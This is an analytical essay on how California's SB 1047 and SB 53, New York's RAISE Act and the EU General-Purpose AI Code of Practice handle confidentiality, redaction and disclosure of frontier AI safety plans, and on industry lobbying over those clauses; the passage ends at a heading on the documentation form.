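# Industry Lobbying for Confidentiality Exemptions in AI Legislation

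## What a confidentiality exemption in a disclosure law does

A confidentiality exemption lets a company withhold information that a disclosure law would otherwise require, or keeps information given to the government from the public. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and New York and a group of experts in the European Union have written disclosure rules for developers of the most advanced AI models, and these rules include such exemptions. The central document in these rules is the safety plan, a developer's written account of how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers would rather not publish the whole plan, and some of their reasons are good, but it is difficult to write an exemption that covers those reasons and little else.

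Four texts matter here. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The EU Code is a voluntary text by 13 independent experts. The European Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and has since confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

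*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the New York amendment as a substantial overhaul. It is easiest to treat the two versions as separate laws. The June 2025 bill is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the amended version is the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

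The parties that lobbied on these texts were AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others), technology trade groups, and investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that technology companies strongly opposed SB 1047 but split over SB 53. Anthropic backed SB 53 early, OpenAI and Meta gave it mild support while warning against a patchwork of state laws, and the lobby groups stayed opposed. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could violate the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. The Centre thinks the industry was most worried about inconsistent and duplicate rules. If that is right, confidentiality was one request among several, and some changes to confidentiality clauses may have resulted from bargaining over something else. In Europe, model providers were among the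 more than 1,000 stakeholders who gave the drafters input. In New York, the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Two audiences

Disclosed information can go to the public or to the state. The public means everyone with a web browser: journalists, outside researchers and customers, but also rival developers and people looking for a way to steal the model. The state means an attorney general, an emergency-services office, a financial regulator or, in Brussels, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A regulator can promise to keep a document to itself. Nobody can publish a document to researchers and keep it from thieves. (The EU Code adds a group in between. In ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to giving information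 to "downstream providers", the companies that build a developer's model into their own products, as well as to the AI Office.)

A confidentiality exemption can keep a document from the public while letting the state see it, and sometimes the exemption makes the state's access possible. In SB 1047, the California Legislature gave the attorney general the full safety plan on request and exempted that copy from the state's public-records law. Without the exemption, a rival could have tried to get the plan by requesting it from the attorney general, so developers would have had good reason to resist handing it over.

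A law may require a developer to post its safety plan on its website without requiring it to give the state an unredacted copy. Officials then see the same redacted text as the public. California's SB 53 takes this approach to safety plans. For critical safety incidents, however, it requires developers to report to the state and gives the public no right to see the reports.

Severe-incident reports under SB 53 go to the authorities and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Legislature and the Governor receive a yearly summary with the details anonymised and aggregated. The United States Studies Centre describes severe incidents as going first to the authorities and then to the public, which shows how easily a duty to inform the government can be confused with a duty to inform the public.

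### Trade secrets and public records

All the American texts allow a developer to withhold trade secrets. California defines them in section 3426.1 of its Civil Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces. The information, such as a formula, method, process or compilation, must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it. Its owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Both conditions depend on facts that the company knows best. No office registers trade secrets or checks them in advance, so the company that wants to withhold a passage decides first whether it qualifies.

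California's definition of a trade secret is also wider than some. Snell & Wilmer's *Anything but Uniform* (2015), a law firm's comparison of state statutes, notes that California dropped the requirement that others could not readily ascertain the information. The New York State Senate kept that requirement in its bill of June 2025. Suppose a developer keeps secret the rate at which its public model refuses dangerous questions, but any rival with an account could measure that rate in an afternoon. The rate would hardly be a trade secret under the New York wording, but it still might be under California's, as long as nobody has measured it and spread the result.

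Public-records law presumes that government records are open. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S67* quotes the state's rule that each agency shall "make available for public inspection and copying all records" apart from those on a list of exceptions. One exception on the list, part of which appears in another New York State Senate bill, covers records that a state or federal statute exempts from disclosure. A public-records exemption in an AI law is such a statute, so the agency can refuse a journalist's request for a report without checking whether it contains anything sensitive. The exemption covers the whole document, including its date, while a redaction would remove only a passage.

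Trade-secret status alone does not determine what an agency must release. California's trade-secret act, in an older copy on Justia, expressly leaves the disclosure of agency records to the public-records law. A developer that sends a regulator a confidential document therefore has good reason to want an express exemption, because without one it must rely on the general exceptions and an official's interpretation of them.

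California's constitution also requires lawmakers to give their reasons in findings whenever a statute limits public access to official writings. In SB 53, the Legislature exempted incident reports, employees' reports and internal-use risk assessments (a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally). In its finding, the Legislature made no reference to trade secrets and said that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

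### Commercial reasons and security reasons

A developer may have commercial or security reasons to withhold information. If it spent a year writing test problems in virology, it has a commercial reason to stop a rival from copying them for free. Publishing the problems would hurt the company, but it might help the public if the rival's own testing improved. The developer has a security reason to withhold the part of its safety plan that describes which servers hold its model weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model) and how staff get access to them. A thief could use that description to steal the model, which could harm people who have no connection with the company.

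A commercial reason for confidentiality is much weaker when the reader is a regulator, because an attorney general does not compete with AI developers. It still has some force, since regulators leak and officials change jobs. A security reason is stronger, because every extra copy of the information could be stolen. This is presumably why SB 53 limits access to the internal-use reports to state staff with a specific need to know. One would therefore expect a clause protecting trade secrets to keep information from the public but not from the regulator, though the actual clauses may not work this way.

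The two reasons overlap in practice. Virology problems are expensive to write and may contain dangerous detail, so a developer could withhold them for either reason and cite whichever is more persuasive. Neither reason covers information that is merely embarrassing. A bad test result may drive away customers, and a lawyer might argue that it is a trade secret, but that would be a stretch because a rival could not use it to build anything.

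### Six questions for comparing drafts

Bills change through many small edits, and labels such as "clarifying" or "technical" are a poor guide to what an edit does. Six questions are enough to tell whether an edit changed what anyone can read.

1. Which documents must exist? Candidates include a safety plan, a record of tests, an auditor's report and an incident report.
2. Which of them must the developer publish? The rest go to the state or stay in the company.
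3. On what grounds may the developer withhold parts? Trade secrets and public safety are grounds in all the American texts. Some add cybersecurity, national security or the privacy of employees and customers.
4. How strict is the test? The words in use are "necessary", "reasonably necessary" and "appropriate".
5. Must the developer explain a redaction, and in how much detail?
6. Who may read the unredacted text: the attorney general, a regulator, an outside auditor, or nobody?

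On paper, "necessary" is the strictest of the three words. Under "reasonably necessary", the test in SB 1047, a developer that redacts too much still complies if its view of the risk was sensible. "Appropriate" alone would leave nearly everything to the developer's judgement. The New York State Senate used the phrase "appropriate redactions" in the June 2025 bill, but defined it as redactions that a developer may make "when necessary" for certain purposes, so the stricter standard applies.

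The strictness of the test also matters less if nobody outside the company can read the unredacted text. An official who cannot see what was redacted has no good way to judge whether the redaction was necessary, short of a formal investigation or a lawsuit. A duty to explain redactions helps, but a company can write "trade secret" as easily for a weak claim as for a strong one. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California changed the test from "reasonably necessary" to "necessary", added a duty to explain, and dropped the attorney general's access to the full plan. The first two changes bind the developer more closely, but the third leaves fewer people in a position to notice a breach.

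### An invented safety-plan page

Imagine one page from the safety plan of a fictional developer. It has three lines:

- **Threshold:** a model counts as dangerous if it solves 60 of the company's 100 virology problems.
- **Score:** the new model solved 52.
- **Protection:** the weights sit on an isolated cluster, and two named engineers must both approve any copy.

(In practice the score would more likely appear in a transparency report, the document a developer publishes when it releases a model. Putting everything on one page keeps the example short.)

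Under the starting law, the developer must write all three lines and publish the plan. It may black out only what it must to protect trade secrets or security, and it must give a reason for each redaction. The attorney general may read the full text on request, and that copy is exempt from public-records requests. The developer blacks out the protection line but leaves the threshold in, because the number 60 is of little use to a rival that does not have the problems. Each further row of the table changes only one of the six answers.

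| Change to the starting law | What the public reads | What the attorney general reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Threshold, score, and a reason for the gap | All three lines |
| The developer need not record the score | Threshold, and a reason for the gap | Threshold and protection |
| The plan goes to the state only | Nothing | All three lines |
| "Commercially sensitive information" becomes a ground, and the developer uses it for the score | Threshold, and reasons for two gaps | All three lines |
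| The test falls from "necessary" to "appropriate", and the developer blacks out the threshold too | Score, and reasons for two gaps | All three lines |
| The developer need not explain redactions | Threshold and score, with an unexplained gap | All three lines |
| The attorney general loses unredacted access | Threshold, score, and a reason for the gap | Threshold and score |

The last change would leave the company's web page the same, but only the company could then read how it protects the weights. Sending the plan only to the state would keep the entire plan from the public without changing what the attorney general sees. A single redaction can also make the text around it hard to interpret. A reader who learns that the model solved 52 problems, but not that 60 is the danger threshold, cannot tell whether the company has a comfortable margin or almost none.

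### Exemptions and removed duties

A confidentiality exemption lets a developer withhold part of a document that the law requires it to produce. If lawmakers instead remove the duty to record a score, the developer can leave the score out without needing an exemption, and transparency still shrinks.

The New York State Senate's June 2025 bill required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and to keep that record for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The rewritten Act omits this duty. The omission is separate from the Act's redaction clause, so someone who read only that clause would miss it.

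A narrower definition of a reportable incident can also keep information from the public. Under SB 1047, a theft of model weights was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that injures nobody will therefore usually produce no mandatory report for the public-records exemption to cover.

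Removed duties are harder to trace than redactions. A redaction is visible in the published document, often with a stated reason, and SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act require the developer to keep the unredacted original for five years. A deleted duty appears only in earlier drafts of the bill. A lobbyist who wants a duty removed can also call it costly, duplicative or premature, and may well mean it, without mentioning secrecy. A count of requests labelled "confidentiality" will therefore be too low. Counting every deletion as a win for secrecy would give too high a number, since some developers will still write, and even publish, the document the duty would have required.

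## How SB 1047 came to require redacted safety plans (California, 2024)

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. From the spring until mid-August, his drafts required developers to file their full safety plans with a new state office and gave the public no general right to read them. Since the plans would not be published, the bill needed no redaction clause. Two weeks before the final votes, Wiener dropped the office and required developers to publish their plans instead of filing them. He added the redaction clause as part of that change, so whether it was a concession to secrecy depends on whether it is compared with the earlier filing rule or with full publication.

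### March to July: the full plan goes to the state

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised the 20 March version of the bill for a hearing in April. In that version, Wiener proposed a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. Developers of the most powerful models would give the Division their safety plans and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The Division would publish the incident reports in anonymised form and run "confidential fora" where developers could share ways to manage risk. By June, the bill no longer included the fora.

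A developer did not have to write a safety plan if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, or came close to one, and certified this to the Division under penalty of perjury before training began. It still had to give the state its reasons.

In June an Assembly committee abolished the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to write a plan. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out that developers claiming the exemption would be judging a model that did not yet exist. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22", though the Chamber is unlikely to have wanted the exemption abolished. A covered model then meant one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any model of the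 time, at a cost above $100 million. Some heavily fine-tuned versions counted too. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript that CalMatters publishes.

After the June amendments, developers had three main duties to disclose:

- They had to file the full safety plan with the Division, and an updated copy within 10 business days of any change.
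- They had to certify their compliance to the Division every year. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* from that summer confirms that the certification was under penalty of perjury. It included the developer's assessment of the harms its model might cause, and of the risk that following the plan would not prevent them.
- They had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours, and the Division would publish anonymised versions.

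The plan also had to describe the developer's tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. An official at the Division could in principle have hired a laboratory to rerun a test and compare the results, but journalists and academics had no such right. The section that required the filing did not exempt the plan from public-records requests. Unless another section did, a journalist could have requested a copy, and the Division would have had to rely on the general exceptions to withhold it. Even so, a request that the Division could contest would have given the public much less access than posting the plan online.

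This fit poorly with how the committee presented the bill. Its staff opened their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that the companies had "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. The staff wrote that SB 1047 would strengthen those obligations. But as the bill stood in June, it strengthened only the companies' obligation to inform the state about their safety plans.

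### The amendments of August

Wiener's office made the main changes in a package of amendments dated 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, gives the fullest account of them. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, so he had a reason to present the amendments as improvements, but his account of the disclosure clauses closely matches the final text.

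According to Calvin, the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders worried about institutional overhead. With no Division to receive the full plans and audit reports, developers would now publish them with redactions and show the attorney general the full versions on request.

The California Legislature lists two sets of Assembly amendments in August 2024, dated the 19th and the 22nd. The official summary of the 22 August version already includes the attorney general's unredacted access and the public-records exemption. The redaction clause therefore almost certainly entered the bill with the 15 August package, which the Legislature would have printed on the 19th.

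| Document | June and July drafts | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Full copy to the Division | Redacted copy published and sent to the attorney general, who may see the full plan on request |
| Audit report | Full copy to the Division, from 2028 | Redacted copy published and sent to the attorney general, who may see the full report on request, from 2026 |
| Replicable detail of tests | In the safety plan, before training | In the developer's own records, before release |
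| Statement of compliance | To the Division, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
| Incident report | To the Division within 72 hours; anonymised version published | To the attorney general within 72 hours; no duty to publish |

Calvin's overview explains most of these changes but omits two. The start date for compulsory audits moved from 2028 to 2026, a change already in the 22 August version. The final text also no longer assigns anyone to publish anonymised incident reports. Calvin writes that the Division's three most important responsibilities (updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) went to the state's Government Operations Agency, but publishing these reports was not one of them. There is no sign that anyone asked for this change, and it looks like a side effect of abolishing the office that was supposed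 to publish them.

### The final redaction clause

The California Legislature put the rules for safety plans in section 22603(a)(7) and repeated them, nearly word for word, for audit reports in section 22603(e).

Before training a covered model, the developer must "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of its safety plan and send the same copy to the attorney general. If it makes a material change to the plan, it has 30 days to publish and send a new version. It must keep the unredacted original, with a record of all revisions, for as long as the model is available plus five years.

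The developer may redact a passage on three grounds:

1. public safety;
2. trade secrets, as California's Civil Code defines them;
3. "confidential information pursuant to state and federal law".

The bill does not define public safety or list cybersecurity as a separate ground, so a developer that wanted to hide how it guards its model weights would presumably cite public safety. The third ground covers information that another law already protects, which might include classified details from work for the government. A company could not redact a passage merely because it was commercially sensitive, but would have to show that it was a trade secret or fell under another confidentiality law. However, in the finding that the state constitution requires, lawmakers justified the limit on public access by referring to "corporate proprietary information", a looser phrase than "trade secrets". This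 wording does not change the test for redactions, but it shows that commercial secrecy was part of the official reason in 2024, unlike in SB 53's finding a year later.

Every redaction must be "reasonably necessary" to protect something on the list, but the developer does not have to explain redactions to readers. The attorney general can ask the developer for the redacted text without suspecting wrongdoing, getting a court order or giving a reason. The bill does not limit how often the attorney general may ask or how long the developer may take to answer.

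The public-records exemption covered both the safety plan and the audit report. The bill had no such exemption for the yearly statement of compliance or for incident reports, so the attorney general could have refused a journalist's request for those only under a general exception.

Besides giving the attorney general access to unredacted material, the bill required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor the unredacted documents needed for the job. Because the audit covered compliance with all of section 22603, including the redaction rules, the auditor would have had to check whether the developer's redactions were reasonably necessary. Calvin mentions this as one of the purposes of auditing. The audit is probably the best safeguard in the clause, since it does not depend on an official thinking to ask.

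Its weak point is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor and also publishes the redacted version of the auditor's report. If the auditor wrote that the developer had blacked out four pages without good reason, the developer could try to black out that finding too, by arguing that it described the contents of the pages. The attorney general could still read the finding, but only by requesting the full report.

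A developer that redacted too much would also have been unlikely to face a fine. In the same August package, Wiener limited civil penalties for developers' safety violations to those that cause death, injury, damage or theft, or that pose an imminent risk to public safety. Excessive redaction would rarely do any of these things. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to remove the redaction, but that remedy would have been slow. An auditor who deliberately misrepresented something in the report would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

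### What Anthropic asked for

The redaction language closely resembles part of an earlier lobbying letter. On 23 July, about three weeks before the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company took a "support if amended" position, a formal promise to support the bill if lawmakers made specific changes.

Most of the letter is about enforcement. Anthropic wanted a company to share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its safety plan had contributed. It opposed letting the state prescribe what a plan must contain, or sue companies over inadequate plans before any harm had occurred. Published plans suit liability after harm because they put each company's idea of reasonable care on the record, which is why Anthropic described them as "public artifacts." Publication would also have been a small burden for Anthropic, which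 had already adopted such a policy. It reminded Wicks that 16 companies, itself included, had promised in Seoul that May to publish their plans.

Six of its requests affected who would learn what:

- Anthropic asked that developers publish a plan "redacted as appropriate" and keep a copy for five years, in place of filing plans and various other documents with the Division. Partly adopted. Publication did replace automatic filing of the full plan. But lawmakers set a stricter test for redactions, lengthened the retention period, gave the attorney general unredacted access and kept the yearly statement of compliance.
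- It asked for lower expectations of "completely precise and independently reproducible testing procedures". Its practical argument was that a training run can last months, so a developer cannot list every test in full before the run begins. Partly adopted. Developers could record the tests later, before release, and only "as and when reasonably possible", but the record still had to let third parties replicate the tests.
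- It asked for 15 days to report a safety incident, on the ground that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people responding to it. Refused. (The 15-day figure returned in SB 53.)
- It asked for narrower whistleblower rules, covering only false statements about the safety plan and failures to follow it, and only direct employees. It argued that broad rules could produce spurious complaints that leak intellectual property. Mostly refused. The final text protects employees who report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company has broken no law, and it counts contractors who work on such risks as employees. Contractors did gain some relief, since they no longer needed internal complaint systems of their own.
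- It asked lawmakers to remove references to perjury. Adopted.
- It asked them to delete a duty on developers and cloud providers to publish uniform price lists, which it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk. Adopted.

Anthropic listed the request for a redacted public plan under "minor changes", along with its requests on tests, deadlines and perjury. The letter never mentions trade secrets. Its only explicit appeal to commercial secrecy is the remark about whistleblowers leaking intellectual property, and lawmakers largely refused the request it supported. Anthropic raised no concern with Wicks about an official reading its full safety plan. Its stated objections to the Division were that the office would have vague and wide powers and might write bad rules.

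Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom in a letter on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but it was not certain. It said lawmakers had not addressed some issues, including the incident deadline and the whistleblower rules, and it still had doubts about the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions.

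In his letter to the governor, Amodei argued for more openness in general, on the ground that "the public and lawmakers have no way to verify adherence to these plans". He did not object to the redaction test or to the attorney general's right to read the full plan. The governor was deciding whether to sign the bill, so the letter would have been a natural place to raise concerns about trade secrets, though companies do praise transparency when they write to governors.

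### What the other opponents argued

Unlike Anthropic, which wanted the bill changed, much of the organised opposition wanted no bill at all. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 19 organisations as opponents. They include the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, as well as groups with a less obvious interest in the bill, such as the Flasher Barricade Association. Two more organisations, including the software industry group BSA, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. No developer of frontier models appears on either list under its own name.

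The committee's staff quoted three passages from the Chamber of Commerce, which wrote for a coalition of trade associations. One is the complaint about having to certify a model before training it. In another, the Chamber objected that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control, and that this would discourage them from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. In the third, the Chamber said that the bill was inconsistent with federal rules, that its requirements were vague and perhaps technically impossible, and that it regulated the technology instead of risky uses. The Chamber also warned of high compliance costs, harsh penalties and harm to startups.

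The staff quoted Chamber of Progress once. The group feared that the bill would favour the largest existing models, discourage new ones and entrench the leading companies.

The four passages are about liability, scope, cost, competition and open models, and none concerns confidentiality. The closest any comes to disclosure is the Chamber of Commerce's reference to "potential criminal liability", which probably means the perjury clause. That clause made it riskier to give the state false information but did not affect whether the information would become public.

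This evidence is suggestive but thin. The committee's staff chose the passages and may have left out other arguments from the groups' letters. The analysis names TechNet but doesn't describe its arguments. The passages are also a poor guide to what OpenAI, Google or Meta wanted individually. On the other hand, the June draft would have given a new agency every developer's full plan, including replicable test procedures. A trade association worried about its members' secrets therefore had more to object to in June than in August, yet the arguments in the committee's summary were about other things.

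### Whether the redaction clause weakened the bill

Under the July version of the bill, the state would have received every safety plan complete. By September, after the August change, it would have received a redacted copy and would have had to ask for the rest. An AI company had proposed the redactions. A critic could describe the change accurately with these facts alone, but that description would leave out the public.

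Under the June text, the public would not have seen the plans, so the redaction clause did not reduce public access. Under the final text, anyone could have read a plan except for the passages that met the test for redaction. Outside researchers could have compared two companies' plans, and former employees could have noticed when a plan did not match what they remembered. The public would also have gained a redacted audit report, which was perhaps more valuable than the plan because an independent auditor would have written it.

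The public did lose the anonymised incident reports. Some readers may also have expected the bill to make developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, which *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, listed among the required disclosures. In the final text, that assessment is part of the statement of compliance, which goes to the attorney general.

The change from automatic filing to access on request weakened the state's oversight, more in practice than in law. The attorney general could request the unredacted plan at any time, and the redacted copy would have shown where text was missing. But the Division was to have been a specialist office, funded by fees on developers, that reviewed certifications and wrote technical guidance. The attorney general runs a law-enforcement office with many other duties. Someone there would have had to read the redacted plan, notice a suspicious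 gap, request the original and understand it. The Government Operations Agency inherited much of the Division's technical work, but lawmakers gave it no right to read the plans.

The state also lost access to the details of the tests, a change that is easy to miss because it did not involve redaction. The June version put these details in a document that went to the Division, while the final text had the developer keep them in its own files. The auditor could see them where necessary, but the attorney general could obtain only the plan and the audit report on request. Calvin says the reason is that testing is iterative and developers cannot always specify tests in advance. That is a fair reason to let them write the tests down later, but it does not explain why the finished record should stay inside the company. Lawmakers could have accepted the later date and still required developers to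 file the record with the state before release.

A published plan may also be less candid than a filed one, because a company that knows its rivals and critics will read the plan has a reason to write less in it. Redaction is then partly unnecessary. Lawmakers tried to prevent this by requiring the plan to describe several matters "in detail", such as the safeguards and the conditions for shutting a model down. They also required the plan to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. No company ever had to comply with these requirements, so it is hard to know how well they would have worked.

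On balance, the redaction clause does not seem to have weakened the bill. The state's position got somewhat worse in August, mainly because lawmakers dropped the Division and moved the test records. They could have kept the Division to read the full plans and also required redacted copies to be published, which would have served both the state and the public better than either draft. Opposition to a new regulator prevented this, and the redaction clause did not cause that opposition.

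### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it a day later. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. That objection is about scope and would apply whatever redactions the bill allowed, so it isn't evidence that the fight over SB 1047 was about trade secrets.

Newsom then convened a working group of experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. SB 53 would rely on transparency to hold the largest developers accountable. One of its main requirements was that they publish their safety plans, a requirement added to SB 1047 only in that bill's last weeks.

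## What the EU Code of Practice sends to the regulator and what it publishes (2024–2025)

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks before Senator Wiener rewrote SB 1047 around published safety plans. The Act instead requires developers to give most of their documents to a regulator, and the main one they must publish is a summary of the content used to train the model. The final text of the EU Code of Practice, which works out the details, gives officials in Brussels more information than California's attorney general would have received under SB 1047, including an outline of how the developer plans to improve its model over the next six months. The public gets only summaries, and only if a condition is met that the developer is the first to interpret.

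### Limits set by the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act, reprinted in *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets out duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. First, the developer must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Second, it must give information to downstream providers, who build on the model.

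Under the Act, developers can withhold some information from downstream providers to protect intellectual property and trade secrets, but their duty to inform the regulator has no such exception. Instead, the seventh paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 53* puts anything officials obtain, "including trade secrets", under the confidentiality rules of Article 78. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to receive trade secrets and keep them confidential.

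Article 78 applies to everyone who helps enforce the Act. In the related recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), lawmakers told them to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, along with public and national security. Officials must also securely store the information they receive. These rules serve much the same purpose as the public-records exemption in SB 1047.

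Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to publish a safety plan. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. These are the most capable models, which could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Code's drafters could therefore defend compulsory publication only as a way to assess or reduce risk, which probably explains the wording they chose. Companies could object that any broader requirement went beyond the Act, and they made that objection constantly.

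### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office chose 13 experts to write the Code and lead its four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired one of the risk groups. *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply.

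*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second. The experts drafting the Code also held workshops for model providers, the companies it would cover. One took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

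The experts sorted much of this feedback under time pressure, and their drafts are an imperfect record of what they thought of it. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they warned that a change they had made might not be kept, and that an unchanged passage might be one they had not got to yet. A clause that stayed the same from November to December is therefore weak evidence that they had rejected requests to change it.

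In March, the experts directly affected disclosure by dropping the key performance indicators, which were measurable targets for checking whether a company kept its commitments. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, so they asked companies for fewer fixed metrics and more reports to the AI Office.

A developer that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

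The final Code and the Act together produce this division between the two audiences:

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan ("Framework") | The unredacted text, within five business days of internal approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on each model ("Model Report") | The text without redactions, normally by the release date | A summary, on the same condition |
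| Model documentation form | Items it asks for | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |
| Training-data summary | The public text | The full summary, which the Act requires |

### The safety plan and the model report

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires safety plans and model reports only for models with systemic risk. A company's safety plan covers all its models and must define tiers of risk, explain which risks the company would accept, and outline the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Companies must send this estimate, which would be valuable to rivals and investors, to the AI Office without being asked.

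The report on each model is more revealing still. The developer must include:

- all evaluation results that help to explain the systemic risks, with an account of the tests, the scoring, and the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the security measures that protect the model;
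- a high-level description of the techniques and assets the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and of how its successors may differ.

The report must also give officials the information they need to judge whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The examples are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and include new scaling laws (regularities in how performance grows with computing power or data) and new architectures that are more efficient or capable than the state of the art.

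The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it, not to protect commercial secrets. For the most capable models on the market, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace the current one. A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and immediately receives an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

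Under Measure 10.2, a developer will publish summaries of its safety plan and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove material to avoid undermining its safeguards or "to protect sensitive commercial information". A summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safeguards. A developer need not publish this summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model that meets the Code's criteria for a safe reference. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety plan either.

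This is looser than the final text of SB 1047 in several ways. Publication is conditional. "Sensitive commercial information" is broader than "trade secret", and the Code's glossary does not define it, so a developer might use it to leave out a low score on a safety test. The developer also does not have to mark or explain what it removes. Because the public version is a summary and not a redacted original, readers cannot tell whether or where anything has been removed.

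Under the Code, the fictional developer would send the AI Office all three lines of its safety-plan page: the danger threshold of 60 virology problems, the score of 52, and the description of how it protects the model weights. In the public summary, the developer might state that the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk and that the weights are stored securely. Both statements would be true, but nobody outside the AI Office and the company could tell that the model was eight problems short of the threshold.

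The condition may turn out stricter than it looks. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should read every measure in light of the aim to assess and reduce systemic risk. Outside scrutiny arguably serves that aim nearly always, because independent researchers find mistakes that a company and a small team of officials miss. A developer could answer that the AI Office already has the full text, so publication adds little. The Code does not settle this argument, but it does give the AI Office both the full text and the published summary, so officials can compare them and challenge a misleadingly thin summary. Nobody in the Californian state government could do that with a plan the government had never read in full.

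The experts had already included the condition in the March 2025 draft, which limited publication to cases "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", so it was not a last-minute concession. They did change what developers had to publish. The March draft called for "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", while in July the experts named two documents that developers must summarise and set a minimum content for one of them. The July wording is more definite but covers less, so I would not call it a clear loss or gain for the public.

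Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities, but no measure in the Code requires anyone to publish these reports or summaries of them. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Code counts the theft of model weights as a breach even if nobody gets hurt, so developers would have to report some thefts that fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident.

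### The documentation form

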